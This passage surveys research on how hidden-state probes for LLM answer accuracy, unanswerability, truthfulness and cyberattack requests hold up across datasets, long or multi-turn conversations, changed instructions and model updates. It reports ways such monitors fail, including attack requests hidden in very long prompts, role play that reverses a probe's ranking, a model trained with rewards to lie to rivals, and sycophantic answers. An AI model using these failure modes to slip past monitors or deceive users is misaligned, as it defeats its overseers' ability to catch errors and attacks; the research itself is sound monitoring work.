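When probes are compared with output signals, every signal should use the same graded answers, at least to set its cut-off and calibrate its scores. HARISSA's probe usually beat likelihood and the margin, but only the probe had been trained on answers to the same tasks. The cut-off for an output signal must also be fitted to the exact prompt.

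Two signals with the same AUROC may catch different errors, so testing whether adding the probe improves the best combination of the other signals is more informative than comparing the probe with each signal separately. The results should include an interval for the improvement and a separate result for wrong answers that the model repeats. If the system makes several attempts at each query, the results should also include within-question AUROC.

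## Accuracy of probes on new datasets, subjects and programming languages

Developers train a probe on the graded answers they have, but users ask questions those answers don't cover. The evidence on how accurate probes remain on such questions is mixed. Semantic entropy probes transferred to new questions better than accuracy probes in one study and worse in another, while a probe for fabricated names and dates did as well on medical questions as on its usual long replies. Some of the disagreement arises because a probe can fail on new data in two ways, and not every test distinguishes them.

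### Lost ranking and shifted scores

Suppose a probe scores two correct answers 0.9 and 0.8 and two wrong answers 0.6 and 0.5. The system delivers any answer that scores at least 0.7 and defers the rest, so it makes the right decision on all four. On a new dataset, every score is 0.25 lower, so the correct answers score 0.65 and 0.55 and the wrong ones 0.35 and 0.25. AUROC is still 1, because both correct answers score above both wrong ones, but the system now defers everything. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 restores the original decisions. An upward shift is more dangerous, because the system then delivers wrong answers.

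The probe may also rank wrong answers above correct ones. If the correct answers score 0.8 and 0.5 and the wrong ones 0.9 and 0.6, AUROC is 0.25 and no threshold helps. A developer can correct a shift in scores with a small graded sample from the new data, but needs new training data or a different probe to fix the ranking. AUROC falls only when the ranking gets worse, whereas accuracy at a fixed threshold falls in both cases.

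### Predicting whether a verdict on code is right

Campos and colleagues studied changes of programming language and benchmark using AUROC, which measures ranking. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote ten programs for each problem and then judged each of their own programs with a single "Yes" or "No". The researchers could then try to predict whether a program passes its tests and whether the model's verdict on it is right. These can differ, because a model that rejects a faulty program has judged it correctly. Predicting whether the verdict is right is useful when a model reviews code and the system has to decide when to run the tests or ask a stronger model.

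For the change of benchmark, the researchers used LiveCodeBench, which contains algorithmic puzzles from programming contests, and BigCodeBench, which contains practical tasks that call software libraries. For the change of language, they used a pool of 454 LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java, and kept each problem on the same side of the split in all three. They compared six predictors:

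- **Confidence** is the probability the model gives to its verdict, or to "Yes" when the target is the program.
- **The probe** is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of the judging prompt, trained on 512 examples of each class.
- **LAT** (linear artificial tomography) takes the difference between the hidden states for a passing and a failing program, repeats this for many problems, and scores new programs along the main direction of these differences. The researchers used it only for program correctness.
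- **EigenScore** measures how far the hidden states of several programs for one problem are spread out, and needs no training.
- **Counterfactual simulation** and the **value probe** use only a small part of the hidden state that controls the verdict.

The table shows how well confidence and the probe predicted whether the verdict was right:

| Training data → test data | Qwen3-Coder: confidence | Qwen3-Coder: probe | gpt-oss: confidence | gpt-oss: probe |
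|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | 0.644 | 0.761 | 0.542 | 0.774 |
| Another language | 0.643 | 0.668 | 0.536 | 0.668 |
| LiveCodeBench → LiveCodeBench | 0.672 | 0.699 | 0.569 | 0.829 |
| LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench | 0.552 | 0.480 | 0.598 | 0.478 |
| BigCodeBench → BigCodeBench | 0.555 | 0.639 | 0.597 | 0.507 |
| BigCodeBench → LiveCodeBench | 0.669 | 0.516 | 0.544 | 0.476 |

Changing the programming language lowered the probe's score by about 0.1 for both models, but the probe still outperformed confidence, whose score hardly changed. The probe lost this advantage when the benchmark changed. For Qwen3-Coder, its score fell from 0.699 to 0.480 on BigCodeBench. Part of that drop reflects how much harder verdicts on BigCodeBench are to predict, since even a probe trained there reached only 0.639. Still, the transferred probe did worse than confidence and slightly worse than chance.

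Qwen3-Coder's loss across languages also varies widely with the language the probe was trained on. The probe trained on C++ scored 0.874 on C++, 0.701 on Java and 0.636 on Python, and accounts for about three quarters of the average loss. Probes trained on Python or Java lost only about 0.04.

### A shortcut through the verdict

The way the models judged programs may explain why these probes transferred badly. On LiveCodeBench, 80% of gpt-oss's programs passed the tests, but the model accepted only 45%. Together with its accuracy as a judge, these rates imply that about 89% of its "Yes" verdicts were right, compared with 27% of its "No" verdicts. A rule that ranks every "Yes" as more likely to be right than every "No" would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.81, close to the probe's 0.829. On BigCodeBench, about 59% of the "Yes" verdicts and 64% of the "No" verdicts were right, so the same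 rule would have an AUROC of about 0.47, almost the same as the transferred probe's.

The probe for gpt-oss may therefore have learned little more than to tell "Yes" from "No". gpt-oss was too strict in all three languages, and the rule would average about 0.70 across them, slightly better than the probe's 0.668 after a change of language. These estimates use rates from one of the three data splits, so the comparison with the probe is approximate.

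Qwen3-Coder's "Yes" verdicts were right about 76% of the time on LiveCodeBench but only 46% on BigCodeBench, while its "No" verdicts were right about 74% of the time on both. Features that appear when the model correctly accepts a contest solution may also appear when it wrongly accepts a program that calls libraries. On C++, about 83% of its "No" verdicts and 39% of its "Yes" verdicts were right, so a probe trained on C++ could gain a lot of accuracy by detecting which verdict the model gave, but this would help less in Python and Java.

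### Predicting whether the program is correct

Probes that predicted whether a program passes its tests stayed above chance on the other benchmark:

| Training data → test data | Qwen3-Coder: confidence | Qwen3-Coder: probe | gpt-oss: confidence | gpt-oss: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | 0.759 | 0.878 | 0.696 | 0.859 |
| Another language | 0.755 | 0.790 | 0.691 | 0.693 |
| LiveCodeBench → LiveCodeBench | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.723 | 0.793 |
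| LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench | 0.650 | 0.656 | 0.648 | 0.575 |
| BigCodeBench → BigCodeBench | 0.648 | 0.688 | 0.646 | 0.649 |
| BigCodeBench → LiveCodeBench | 0.815 | 0.697 | 0.721 | 0.690 |

However, confidence produces this ranking without graded answers, and after a change of benchmark the probe beat it in only one of four cases, by 0.006. After a change of language, the probe beat confidence by 0.035 for Qwen3-Coder, which could be chance, and had almost no lead for gpt-oss. LAT and the two causal methods kept a significant lead of about 0.05 over confidence for Qwen3-Coder, but no trained method had a significant lead for gpt-oss.

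Much of the signal that transfers between programming languages reflects the difficulty of the problem. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on the last prompt token, before the model had written any code, scored 0.891 within a language, while a probe applied after the program was finished scored 0.886. A problem that is hard in Python is usually hard in Java, which would help a probe on the prompt to transfer. For gpt-oss, the program itself mattered more, with scores of 0.720 before the code was written and 0.851 after.

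Within-question AUROC, which compares only programs for the same problem, was low. After a change of programming language, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64 on program correctness, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 with all problems pooled. On verdicts, the trained methods scored about 0.62 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.58 to 0.65 for gpt-oss. These signals therefore help little in choosing which of the ten programs to keep.

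EigenScore isn't trained, so it can't lose accuracy from training on the wrong data, but it was still unreliable. In predicting whether at least half of the programs for a problem would pass, it scored 0.504 on LiveCodeBench and 0.658 on BigCodeBench for Qwen3-Coder. For gpt-oss, it scored 0.660 on LiveCodeBench and 0.518 on BigCodeBench.

### A shortcut through the type of task

In a widely used set of graded texts, the type of task gives away much of the answer, as Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. The dataset, RAGTruth, contains texts in which people marked statements that the source material did not support. Models answered questions from passages, summarised news, or described a business from data in JSON, a structured format. Llama 2 7B made unsupported statements in 86%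 of its business descriptions, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. A detector can therefore do well by flagging every business description, whatever it says:

| Detector | AUROC, Llama 2 7B | AUROC, Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every business description | 0.712 | 0.809 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.714 | 0.809 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | 0.704 | 0.803 |
| ReDeEP (better of two versions) | 0.746 | 0.824 |

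ReDeEP, the detector on which SEReDeEP builds, looks for signs that the model is relying on memory instead of the source. Its token-level version had an AUROC of 0.732 on the whole dataset for Llama 2 7B, but only 0.636 on answers, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions. Pooling the tasks inflates AUROC just as pooling easy and hard questions does. Dubanowska and colleagues also trained a linear probe to recognise the JSON task from the hidden states, and it made no ranking errors. Any probe could therefore have used the task as a shortcut, although this doesn't prove that every probe did.

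All the detectors did badly on new data. After training or tuning on RAGTruth, logistic regression scored 0.514, ReDeEP 0.516 and Azaria and Mitchell's classifier 0.552 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. A logistic regression trained on SQuAD itself scored 0.686. When the researchers trained four kinds of classifier on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another, 23 of the 24 results for Llama 2 7B were between 0.45 and 0.59.

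Some of these failures may come from a shift in the probe's scores rather than a loss of its ability to rank answers. For Llama 2 7B, the AUROCs for logistic regression nearly always equal the probe's accuracy averaged over the two classes, which is the value AUROC takes when researchers compute it from yes/no decisions instead of scores. A probe that ranked the SQuAD answers well but put them all on one side of the threshold would then get 0.5. The AUROCs for ReDeEP and for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier don't follow this pattern, so their low values are better evidence of a lost ability to rank answers.

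The test was also hard because RAGTruth and SQuAD differ in text length, kind of error and grader. In RAGTruth, people label long texts, and one unsupported statement makes a text a failure. SQuAD asks for short answers, which a language model graded.

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with a simple rule based on features of the dataset, and always testing on a dataset not used for training or tuning. Shortcuts can also affect the acting model. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) examines misleading associations in training data that cause a model to make consistent, confident errors, which detectors based on confidence, agreement and hidden states can all miss.

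### Questions the passage cannot answer

Some signals transfer much better. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) looked for signs that a passage doesn't contain the answer to a question. Like Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, they used the difference between two average hidden states as a direction, here for unanswerable and answerable questions. To choose the layer and token, they added each candidate direction to the model's hidden states and kept the one that made the model most likely to reply "unanswerable".

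One study compared a direction in the models' hidden states with logistic regression on four datasets, using Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. On the dataset used for training, logistic regression detected about 87% of unanswerable questions and the direction detected about 83%. On new datasets, the detection rate fell by an average of 30.2% for logistic regression and 7.4% for the direction.

This measure makes the difference look larger than it is, because a classifier whose scores shift can miss many unanswerable questions even if it still ranks questions as well as before. With a measure that also counted false alarms, the direction led by 1.8% to 11.9% on three datasets. On the fourth, MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the logistic regression led by 8.4% to 12.2%.

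Lavi and colleagues also observed shifted scores directly. The direction still separated the two kinds of question on new datasets, but the best threshold changed. Setting a new threshold on graded questions from each new dataset raised the direction's average lead on the three favourable datasets from 8.1% to 9.7%. They reset the threshold only for the direction, so the comparison doesn't show how much the logistic regression would have recovered with the same correction.

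Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, tested a direction of the same kind against two ways of training the judgement into Qwen2.5-7B. One used a small network that edits the hidden states as the model runs, and the other used LoRA, so neither is strictly a probe. The table shows how often each method correctly judged whether a passage was sufficient, averaged over four datasets and the 12 possible transfers between them:

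| Method | Same dataset | New dataset | Change in points | Points above or below asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference direction | 82.5% | 80.2% | −2.3 | +8.9 |
| Trained edit of hidden states | 84.2% | 67.8% | −16.4 | −3.4 |
| LoRA | 91.2% | 68.9% | −22.2 | −2.3 |

LoRA was the most accurate method on familiar data, but on new data it was less accurate than asking the untrained model whether the passage was sufficient. Results were similar for two smaller Qwen models and Mistral 7B, though in some of them LoRA was as accurate as asking the model, or slightly more accurate, on new data.

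The direction had an advantage in this test because Luo and colleagues reset its threshold to the median score on each new dataset, while the two trained methods kept the thresholds they had learned. Using the median requires no graded answers, but it worked only because exactly half of the questions were unanswerable. If 10% were unanswerable in practice, the system would still defer half of the queries.

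In another experiment, Luo and colleagues trained an edit on MuSiQue that let the model choose "cannot answer", then tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the more plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The model made the right choice 68.2% of the time with its own threshold and 74.4% after they reset the threshold using unlabelled scores. They attribute most of the transfer gap in this experiment to the decision rule. Yet the untrained model reached 78.4% with the same three options and its threshold reset in the same way.

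Luo and colleagues trained a small neural network to judge from the hidden states whether a passage was sufficient to answer a question. When trained on SQuAD and tested on RepLiQA, a set of questions about newly written documents, the network was less accurate than a direction from another dataset, even when both methods had thresholds set on unlabelled data. The system answered or abstained correctly 64.4% of the time with the network and 74.5% with the direction. Training on three datasets and testing on the fourth narrowed the gap. On three of the datasets, the network scored 79.7%, 68.7% and 62.5%, and the direction scored 82.7%, 72.1% and 62.5%.

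### Errors in recalling the prompt

An ordinary trained probe can also keep its advantage on new data. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models eight pairs of words, such as a noun for a person and an action that person must take, followed by random text. Each model then had to name the action for one of the people. The right answer was always in the prompt, but many models got it wrong.

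The probe was a logistic regression that predicted the right action from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. When a model gave the wrong answer, the probe still found the right one about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight actions. The researchers turned its prediction into a score for the model's answer:

score = +c if the probe and the model choose the same action, and −c if they choose different ones

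The score is the probe's confidence in its own choice, made negative when the model writes a different one. If the probe favours "call" with a confidence of 0.8, the score is 0.8 when the model writes "call" and −0.8 when it writes "sign". Across 16 models, this score's AUROC was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence. The AUROC of the probe's confidence alone was only 0.003 higher, because a probe can be confident when the model is wrong.

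Ravulapalli and colleagues then kept the probe fixed and changed the vocabulary, the text between the list and the question, or the amount of material to remember. Across six models, the probe's lead over the model's confidence averaged 0.120 on familiar prompts and 0.100 after these changes. The lead was positive for every model under each change alone, but it became negative for one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, when they combined two changes.

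However, the reported transfer results compare the score only with the model's confidence, which is a fairly weak baseline. On familiar prompts, the score outperformed the entropy of the model's output probabilities by only 0.025 (95% interval −0.025 to 0.078), so entropy might have done just as well on new prompts.

### Why some probes transfer better

Several of the failures occurred because the probes relied on shortcuts, such as the type of task in RAGTruth. In the binding task, Ravulapalli and colleagues drew new pairs of people and actions for every prompt, so the probe couldn't learn which action usually belonged to which person.

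A classifier with many fitted weights can learn such shortcuts more easily than a probe based on the difference between two averages. But the number of weights can't fully explain why some probes transfer and others don't. The binding probe had thousands of weights for each of 25 possible actions and at most 400 training examples, and it still transferred. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probe used a difference between averages, yet it scored close to chance on school word problems.

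A small drop can also reflect a low starting point. When Campos and colleagues predicted program correctness for Qwen3-Coder, LAT's score fell by 0.009 when the programming language changed, while the logistic regression's fell by 0.088. But LAT started lower and ended at 0.799, barely above the logistic regression's 0.790. For gpt-oss, LAT's score fell less but still ended lower, at 0.666 compared with 0.693.

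The kind of error probably also affects how well a probe transfers. A model can determine from its prompt whether a passage contains an answer, or which action a person is assigned, and it has to make the same comparison in every dataset. But whether it judges a program correctly depends on mistakes it hasn't detected, and these vary with the material. A direction for unanswerable questions can help a system defer when its documents don't cover a query, but it isn't designed to catch a wrong answer to a question they do cover. Its good transfer is therefore weak evidence that an accuracy probe would transfer.

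The tests also differ in how much they changed. The binding prompts kept the same format, while moving from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench changed the type of problem, the code style and how the model tends to judge.

### Reading only the part that controls the answer

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, propose causal localisation as a remedy for shortcuts. The method looks for the features of a hidden state that the model uses to work out its answer. These should be more reliable on new data than the many features that accompany correct answers in the training data without helping to produce them, as long as the model still solves the task in the same way.

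To find these features, researchers run the model on two inputs and copy part of the hidden state from one (the source) into the other (the base):

h_new = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base)

The columns of R are a few perpendicular directions that define a subspace. The formula replaces only the part of the base's hidden state that lies in this subspace. Training adjusts R until the model answers the base input as the source's value requires. For code, Campos and colleagues looked for a six-dimensional subspace that carries the verdict from one program to another, and trained it only on programs the model had judged correctly.

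Counterfactual simulation copies a new program's six-dimensional part into 16 other inputs and measures how consistently the model then gives the new program's verdict on them. The value probe is a logistic regression on the same six numbers, trained to predict "Yes" or "No". Its score is |p(Yes) − ½|, so a clear "Yes" and a clear "No" both count as signs of a reliable verdict.

Huang and colleagues tested two causal methods, counterfactual simulation and the value probe, on Llama 3 8B using five language tasks, each changed in two ways. Counterfactual simulation was the best predictor in eight of the ten tests. In one task, the model had to say whether a price fell within a given range. Changing the currency symbol from dollars to lira lowered the AUROC of an ordinary probe from 0.955 to 0.627, of counterfactual simulation from 0.907 to 0.856, and of the value probe from 0.888 to 0.777.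 The value probe was generally weaker than counterfactual simulation. Both causal methods require researchers to know roughly what the model computes. On mixed exam questions, where researchers know little about the computation, confidence was about as good on familiar data.

On code, the remedy worked for one of the two models. These are the AUROCs for predicting whether the verdict was right:

| Method | Qwen3-Coder: same language | Qwen3-Coder: another language | gpt-oss: same language | gpt-oss: another language |
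|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the value probe beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.063). For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead. When Campos and colleagues trained the methods on LiveCodeBench and tested them on BigCodeBench, both causal methods scored below 0.49 for Qwen3-Coder and did no better than confidence for gpt-oss. The causal methods were also no better than the best other method at predicting whether the program was correct.

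After a change of language, probes on random six-dimensional subspaces scored 0.48 to 0.61, while the value probe's learned subspace scored 0.70 to 0.75, so its small number of inputs doesn't explain its success where it worked. The value probe's training may also help. It trains only on right verdicts and treats a firm "Yes" and a firm "No" alike, so it has no direct way to learn that one verdict is more reliable in the training data. This could also explain its lower score for gpt-oss within a language, where knowing which verdict was more reliable helped a lot.

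In gpt-oss, copying the subspace at some layers produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but a value probe on that subspace scored only 0.52 to 0.58 on a new language, no better than one on a random subspace. A subspace can control the verdict without containing much information about whether the verdict is right, because a model can be confident in a wrong verdict. Developers therefore need graded examples to check that the subspace is useful. Finding the subspace takes several GPU hours per layer, but the value probe then takes no more compute to run than an ordinary probe.

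### More varied training data

Training on several sources is a simpler remedy, and it can correct a shifted threshold without any data from the new task. Luo and colleagues trained their edit for abstention on a mixture of MuSiQue and questions about which of two explanations is more plausible, keeping the total number of examples the same. On HellaSwag, the model then wrongly abstained on 9.9% of answerable questions, down from 26.9%. Overall accuracy with the learned threshold was 74.4%, the same as for the version trained on MuSiQue alone after the researchers reset its threshold. This was still below the 78.4% from asking the untrained model.

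Removing differences between datasets worked less well. Luo and colleagues trained a network to adjust hidden states before they are scored along the direction, and penalised it whenever a second network could predict which dataset a state came from. AUROC on HellaSwag was 0.879 without the penalty, 0.877 with a weak one, and 0.784 and 0.833 with two stronger ones. They conclude that removing the differences between datasets also removed some of the information about whether the passage was sufficient.

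## Accuracy of probes when the conversation, the instructions or the model changes

A probe can fail even on questions just like those in its training data. A hidden state depends on all the text before its token, so the same question gives a different vector after a long document, after an argument with the user or under a new system prompt. Updating the acting model also changes the vectors, even when the text stays the same.

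### Long inputs and several turns

Google DeepMind ran into this problem when it built probes for Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes probes that read the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes do not predict whether Gemini's answer is correct.

The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. They then hid attack requests before, after or between large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

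| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe with sliding windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
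| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Averaging token scores explains the worst result. Suppose an attack request has 100 tokens that score 4 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 1.5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but the harmless tokens can still outweigh the attack request.

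Taking the single highest score avoids the dilution but gives every harmless token a chance to raise a false alarm. When the researchers switched a trained attention probe to maximum scores, it missed none of the long attacks and flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. The design they selected is a compromise. It takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

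score = max over t of ( Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ ), with j running from t − 9 to t

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is its weight. Training on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute as training on short ones.

Kramár and colleagues set the cut-offs on short prompts, so their error rates don't show how much of the lost accuracy a new cut-off would have restored. The selected probe missed three times as many multi-turn attacks as short ones, even though its training data included multi-turn conversations. The attack in these conversations emerges gradually, so perhaps no ten-token window contains enough of it to detect.

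An accuracy probe that averages over a long answer has the same dilution problem, for example when a page of correct text contains one wrong date. Obeso and colleagues' probe for fabricated entities scores each token, which avoids the problem in much the same way. The error rates for detecting attack requests don't carry over to accuracy probes, because a request for an attack is in the prompt for the probe to detect, whereas a model can make a mistake without computing anything that marks it as one.

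### A cheap probe backed by a costlier model

The researchers also combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two cut-offs. Prompts that score below the lower cut-off pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and Flash classifies only those in between. One combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Using Flash on about 8% of prompts gave the best results, although the error bars are wide and overlap.

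A deferral system could use the same arrangement, delivering answers with high scores, sending those with low scores to a person, and having a larger model check those in between. The check helps only if the larger model judges these answers better than the probe does, which a developer would have to test on graded answers.

### When the user asks again or disagrees

An accuracy probe can also err in short conversations. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, had several models answer trivia questions and then sent one more message, in which the user asked for the answer again, agreed with it, or called it wrong and supplied either the right answer or a plausible wrong one. The probe was a logistic regression on the final-layer states, averaged over the answer's tokens. Tran trained it only on first answers and then froze it.

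Asking Qwen2.5-7B again hardly changed its answers. Across 200 questions, asking again corrected no wrong answers, while supplying the right answer corrected 65. But asking again raised the probe's score on wrong answers that the model kept by an average of 0.32 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.39), measured on questions outside the probe's training data. A system that delivers answers scoring at least 0.6 could therefore defer a wrong answer that scores 0.40, then deliver the same answer after the user asks again and the score rises to 0.72.

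The score also rose when the model switched to the right answer, and it fell when the user talked the model out of one. Tran concludes that the probe follows the answer the model keeps more than the truth. The table compares the probe with three other signals for Qwen2.5-7B before and after the user argued for a wrong answer:

| Signal | AUROC, before → after | Calibration error, before → after |
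|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 0.848 → 0.649 | 0.118 → 0.260 |
| Token likelihood | 0.852 → 0.630 | 0.230 → 0.411 |
| P(True) | 0.852 → 0.862 | 0.220 → 0.203 |
| Stated confidence | 0.564 → 0.729 | 0.497 → 0.375 |

After an argument, P(True) kept its ability to rank answers, so this form of self-report was a much better reason to defer than the probe. However, the finding about the probe is limited to a few models. On questions outside the training data, the rise on wrong answers that the model kept was smaller for Llama-3-8B and close to zero for Qwen2-7B. The change was negative for Mistral 7B and Phi-4, and its sign depended on the message for Qwen2.5-14B.

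A system could keep the first score whenever the answer stays the same, though Tran did not test this. Deferral also has to bring in new information. Qwen2.5-7B was still wrong on 81 questions when asked a second time. Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two of these, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. A person who only tells the model to check its work will therefore correct very few errors.

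### Conversations that reverse a factuality score

Longer role play can turn a probe's ranking upside down. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained logistic regressions on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They gave the model each question with both possible answers and compared the two scores:

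margin = Σ [score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer)]

A negative margin means that the probe favours the wrong answers.

Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving it two examples of reversed answers made the margin negative. The probe might just have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data. The new probe worked on those prompts but failed in other conversations. In one, the model began to describe the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about chakras.

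The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to 0% over the same conversation. A system using this probe would have delivered wrong answers with high scores when deferral was most needed. Science fiction stories in the prompt had a much weaker effect, and when the model argued both sides of a debate, the scores shifted back and forth with the side it was arguing. The smaller Gemma 3 4B changed little. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, several of them chosen to be extreme, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would cause such a reversal.

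### When the true answer and the prescribed answer coincide

Most training data for accuracy probes comes from prompts that ask for a correct answer. There, the true answer and the answer the model is instructed to give are always the same, so a probe can learn to detect either. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a simple game. The prompt contains a secret bit, which the model should tell to an ally but flip for a rival.

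Let t be 1 or −1 depending on the true bit, and a be 1 or −1 depending on the prescribed answer. Suppose a probe trained on allies computes

score = 0.3t + 0.7a

With allies, a equals t, so the score equals t and the probe makes no mistakes. With rivals, a equals −t, so the score is −0.4t and the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order. A probe with the weights swapped would score 0.4t with rivals and rank every pair correctly. Both probes give the same scores on allies, so testing on allies cannot distinguish them. For any probe trained this way, the AUROCs on rivals for the true bit and the prescribed answer add up to 1.

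Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to every rival. At the final layer, probes trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit when tested on rivals. Probes trained on both allies and rivals reached 1.000, so the hidden states still contained the bit. A score far below chance is therefore no evidence that the model has stopped representing the truth. At earlier layers, the ally-trained probes ranked rivals correctly, so whether a probe still works after the instructions change can depend on the choice of layer.

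Refitting the probe for each new prompt can make it less reliable. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, using 14 different wordings. Probes refitted on allies under each wording scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals, while one frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one wording, both probes were perfect on new ally questions, but on rivals the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

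The true bit is unusually easy to recover in this game because the prompt states it, so the probe may only be detecting a copy of it. The probes trained on both roles also had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, new probes trained on both roles could still recover it, but only at deeper layers. Frozen probes from the original game scored as low as 0.282 there.

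The same ambiguity can arise without lying. If a shop's system prompt states that every item is in stock, an answer that follows the prompt is sometimes false, and an accuracy probe trained on neutral questions may score it as correct. Lu's conflict cases showed a related problem, in which probes tracked the model's judgement instead of correctness.

### Several kinds of truth

Some researchers have found truth probes that work across many subjects, while others have found that probes fail on datasets they weren't trained on. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both can be right, because hidden states contain some directions that separate true from false in many domains and others that do so in only one. They tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds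 and ethics. They also tested them on lies told to please a user, existing honesty tests, and statements made after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest.

Every probe scored above 0.95 on new examples from its own domain. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of statement also worked well on the other four and on some of the honesty tests. But they scored only about 0.55 on the pleasing lies and the pretended dishonesty.

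A probe trained on the pretended dishonesty scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds. The user in the training dataset expects false statements, so the researchers labeled true statements as lies. A probe that learned to call true statements lies would score close to 0 on ordinary data, so 0.28 suggests that this one had partly learned to do so.

One probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. A single direction can therefore work for all the domains, but training on only one domain does not find it. Because the joint probe was trained on labelled examples from every domain, its success does not show that it would be accurate on a new kind of instruction.

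Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98) from a measure of similarity between two probes' weights, w_A and w_B:

similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √( w_Aᵀ Σ w_A × w_Bᵀ Σ w_B )

Σ is the covariance of the hidden states in the new domain, so this formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores there. As expected, a probe does well when its scores agree with those of a probe trained for the domain. The measure explains transfer but can't replace a test, since a developer needs labelled data from the new domain to train the comparison probe.

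In the pleasing lies, which are the closest to user pressure, the user claims expertise and states an answer, and the model abandons its own to agree. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, before any training as assistants, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Most products use chat models, so these probes are weakest in the models where they would be most useful. However, the labels record whether the model changed its answer, and the abandoned answer may also have been wrong, so a low AUROC does not directly measure missed errors.

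### After an update to the acting model

A probe's weights fit the hidden states of one model. If a developer switches to a model whose hidden states have a different length, the probe can't run. If the developer fine-tunes the original model instead, the probe still runs and produces plausible scores, so the developer gets no sign that the scores may be wrong.

How much accuracy a probe loses when its model is updated depends on the kind of update. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, froze probes for four safety tasks on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and then updated the models. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43%, and LoRA on a quantised model in 54%. These cases cover six layers per probe, so a developer who uses only the best layer might see fewer failures. Retraining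 the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the updates changed how the information was represented rather than removing it.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much smaller losses in performance after heavier training. The study took probes for harmful requests from four base models and applied them to the models' chat versions and to versions trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. The choice of task may explain part of the difference from Duan's results. Tsatsos used the XSTest prompts, and the probe trained on XSTest was also the most robust in Duan's experiments, with large drops in 8% of cases, compared with 57% for a probe that detected personal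 information.

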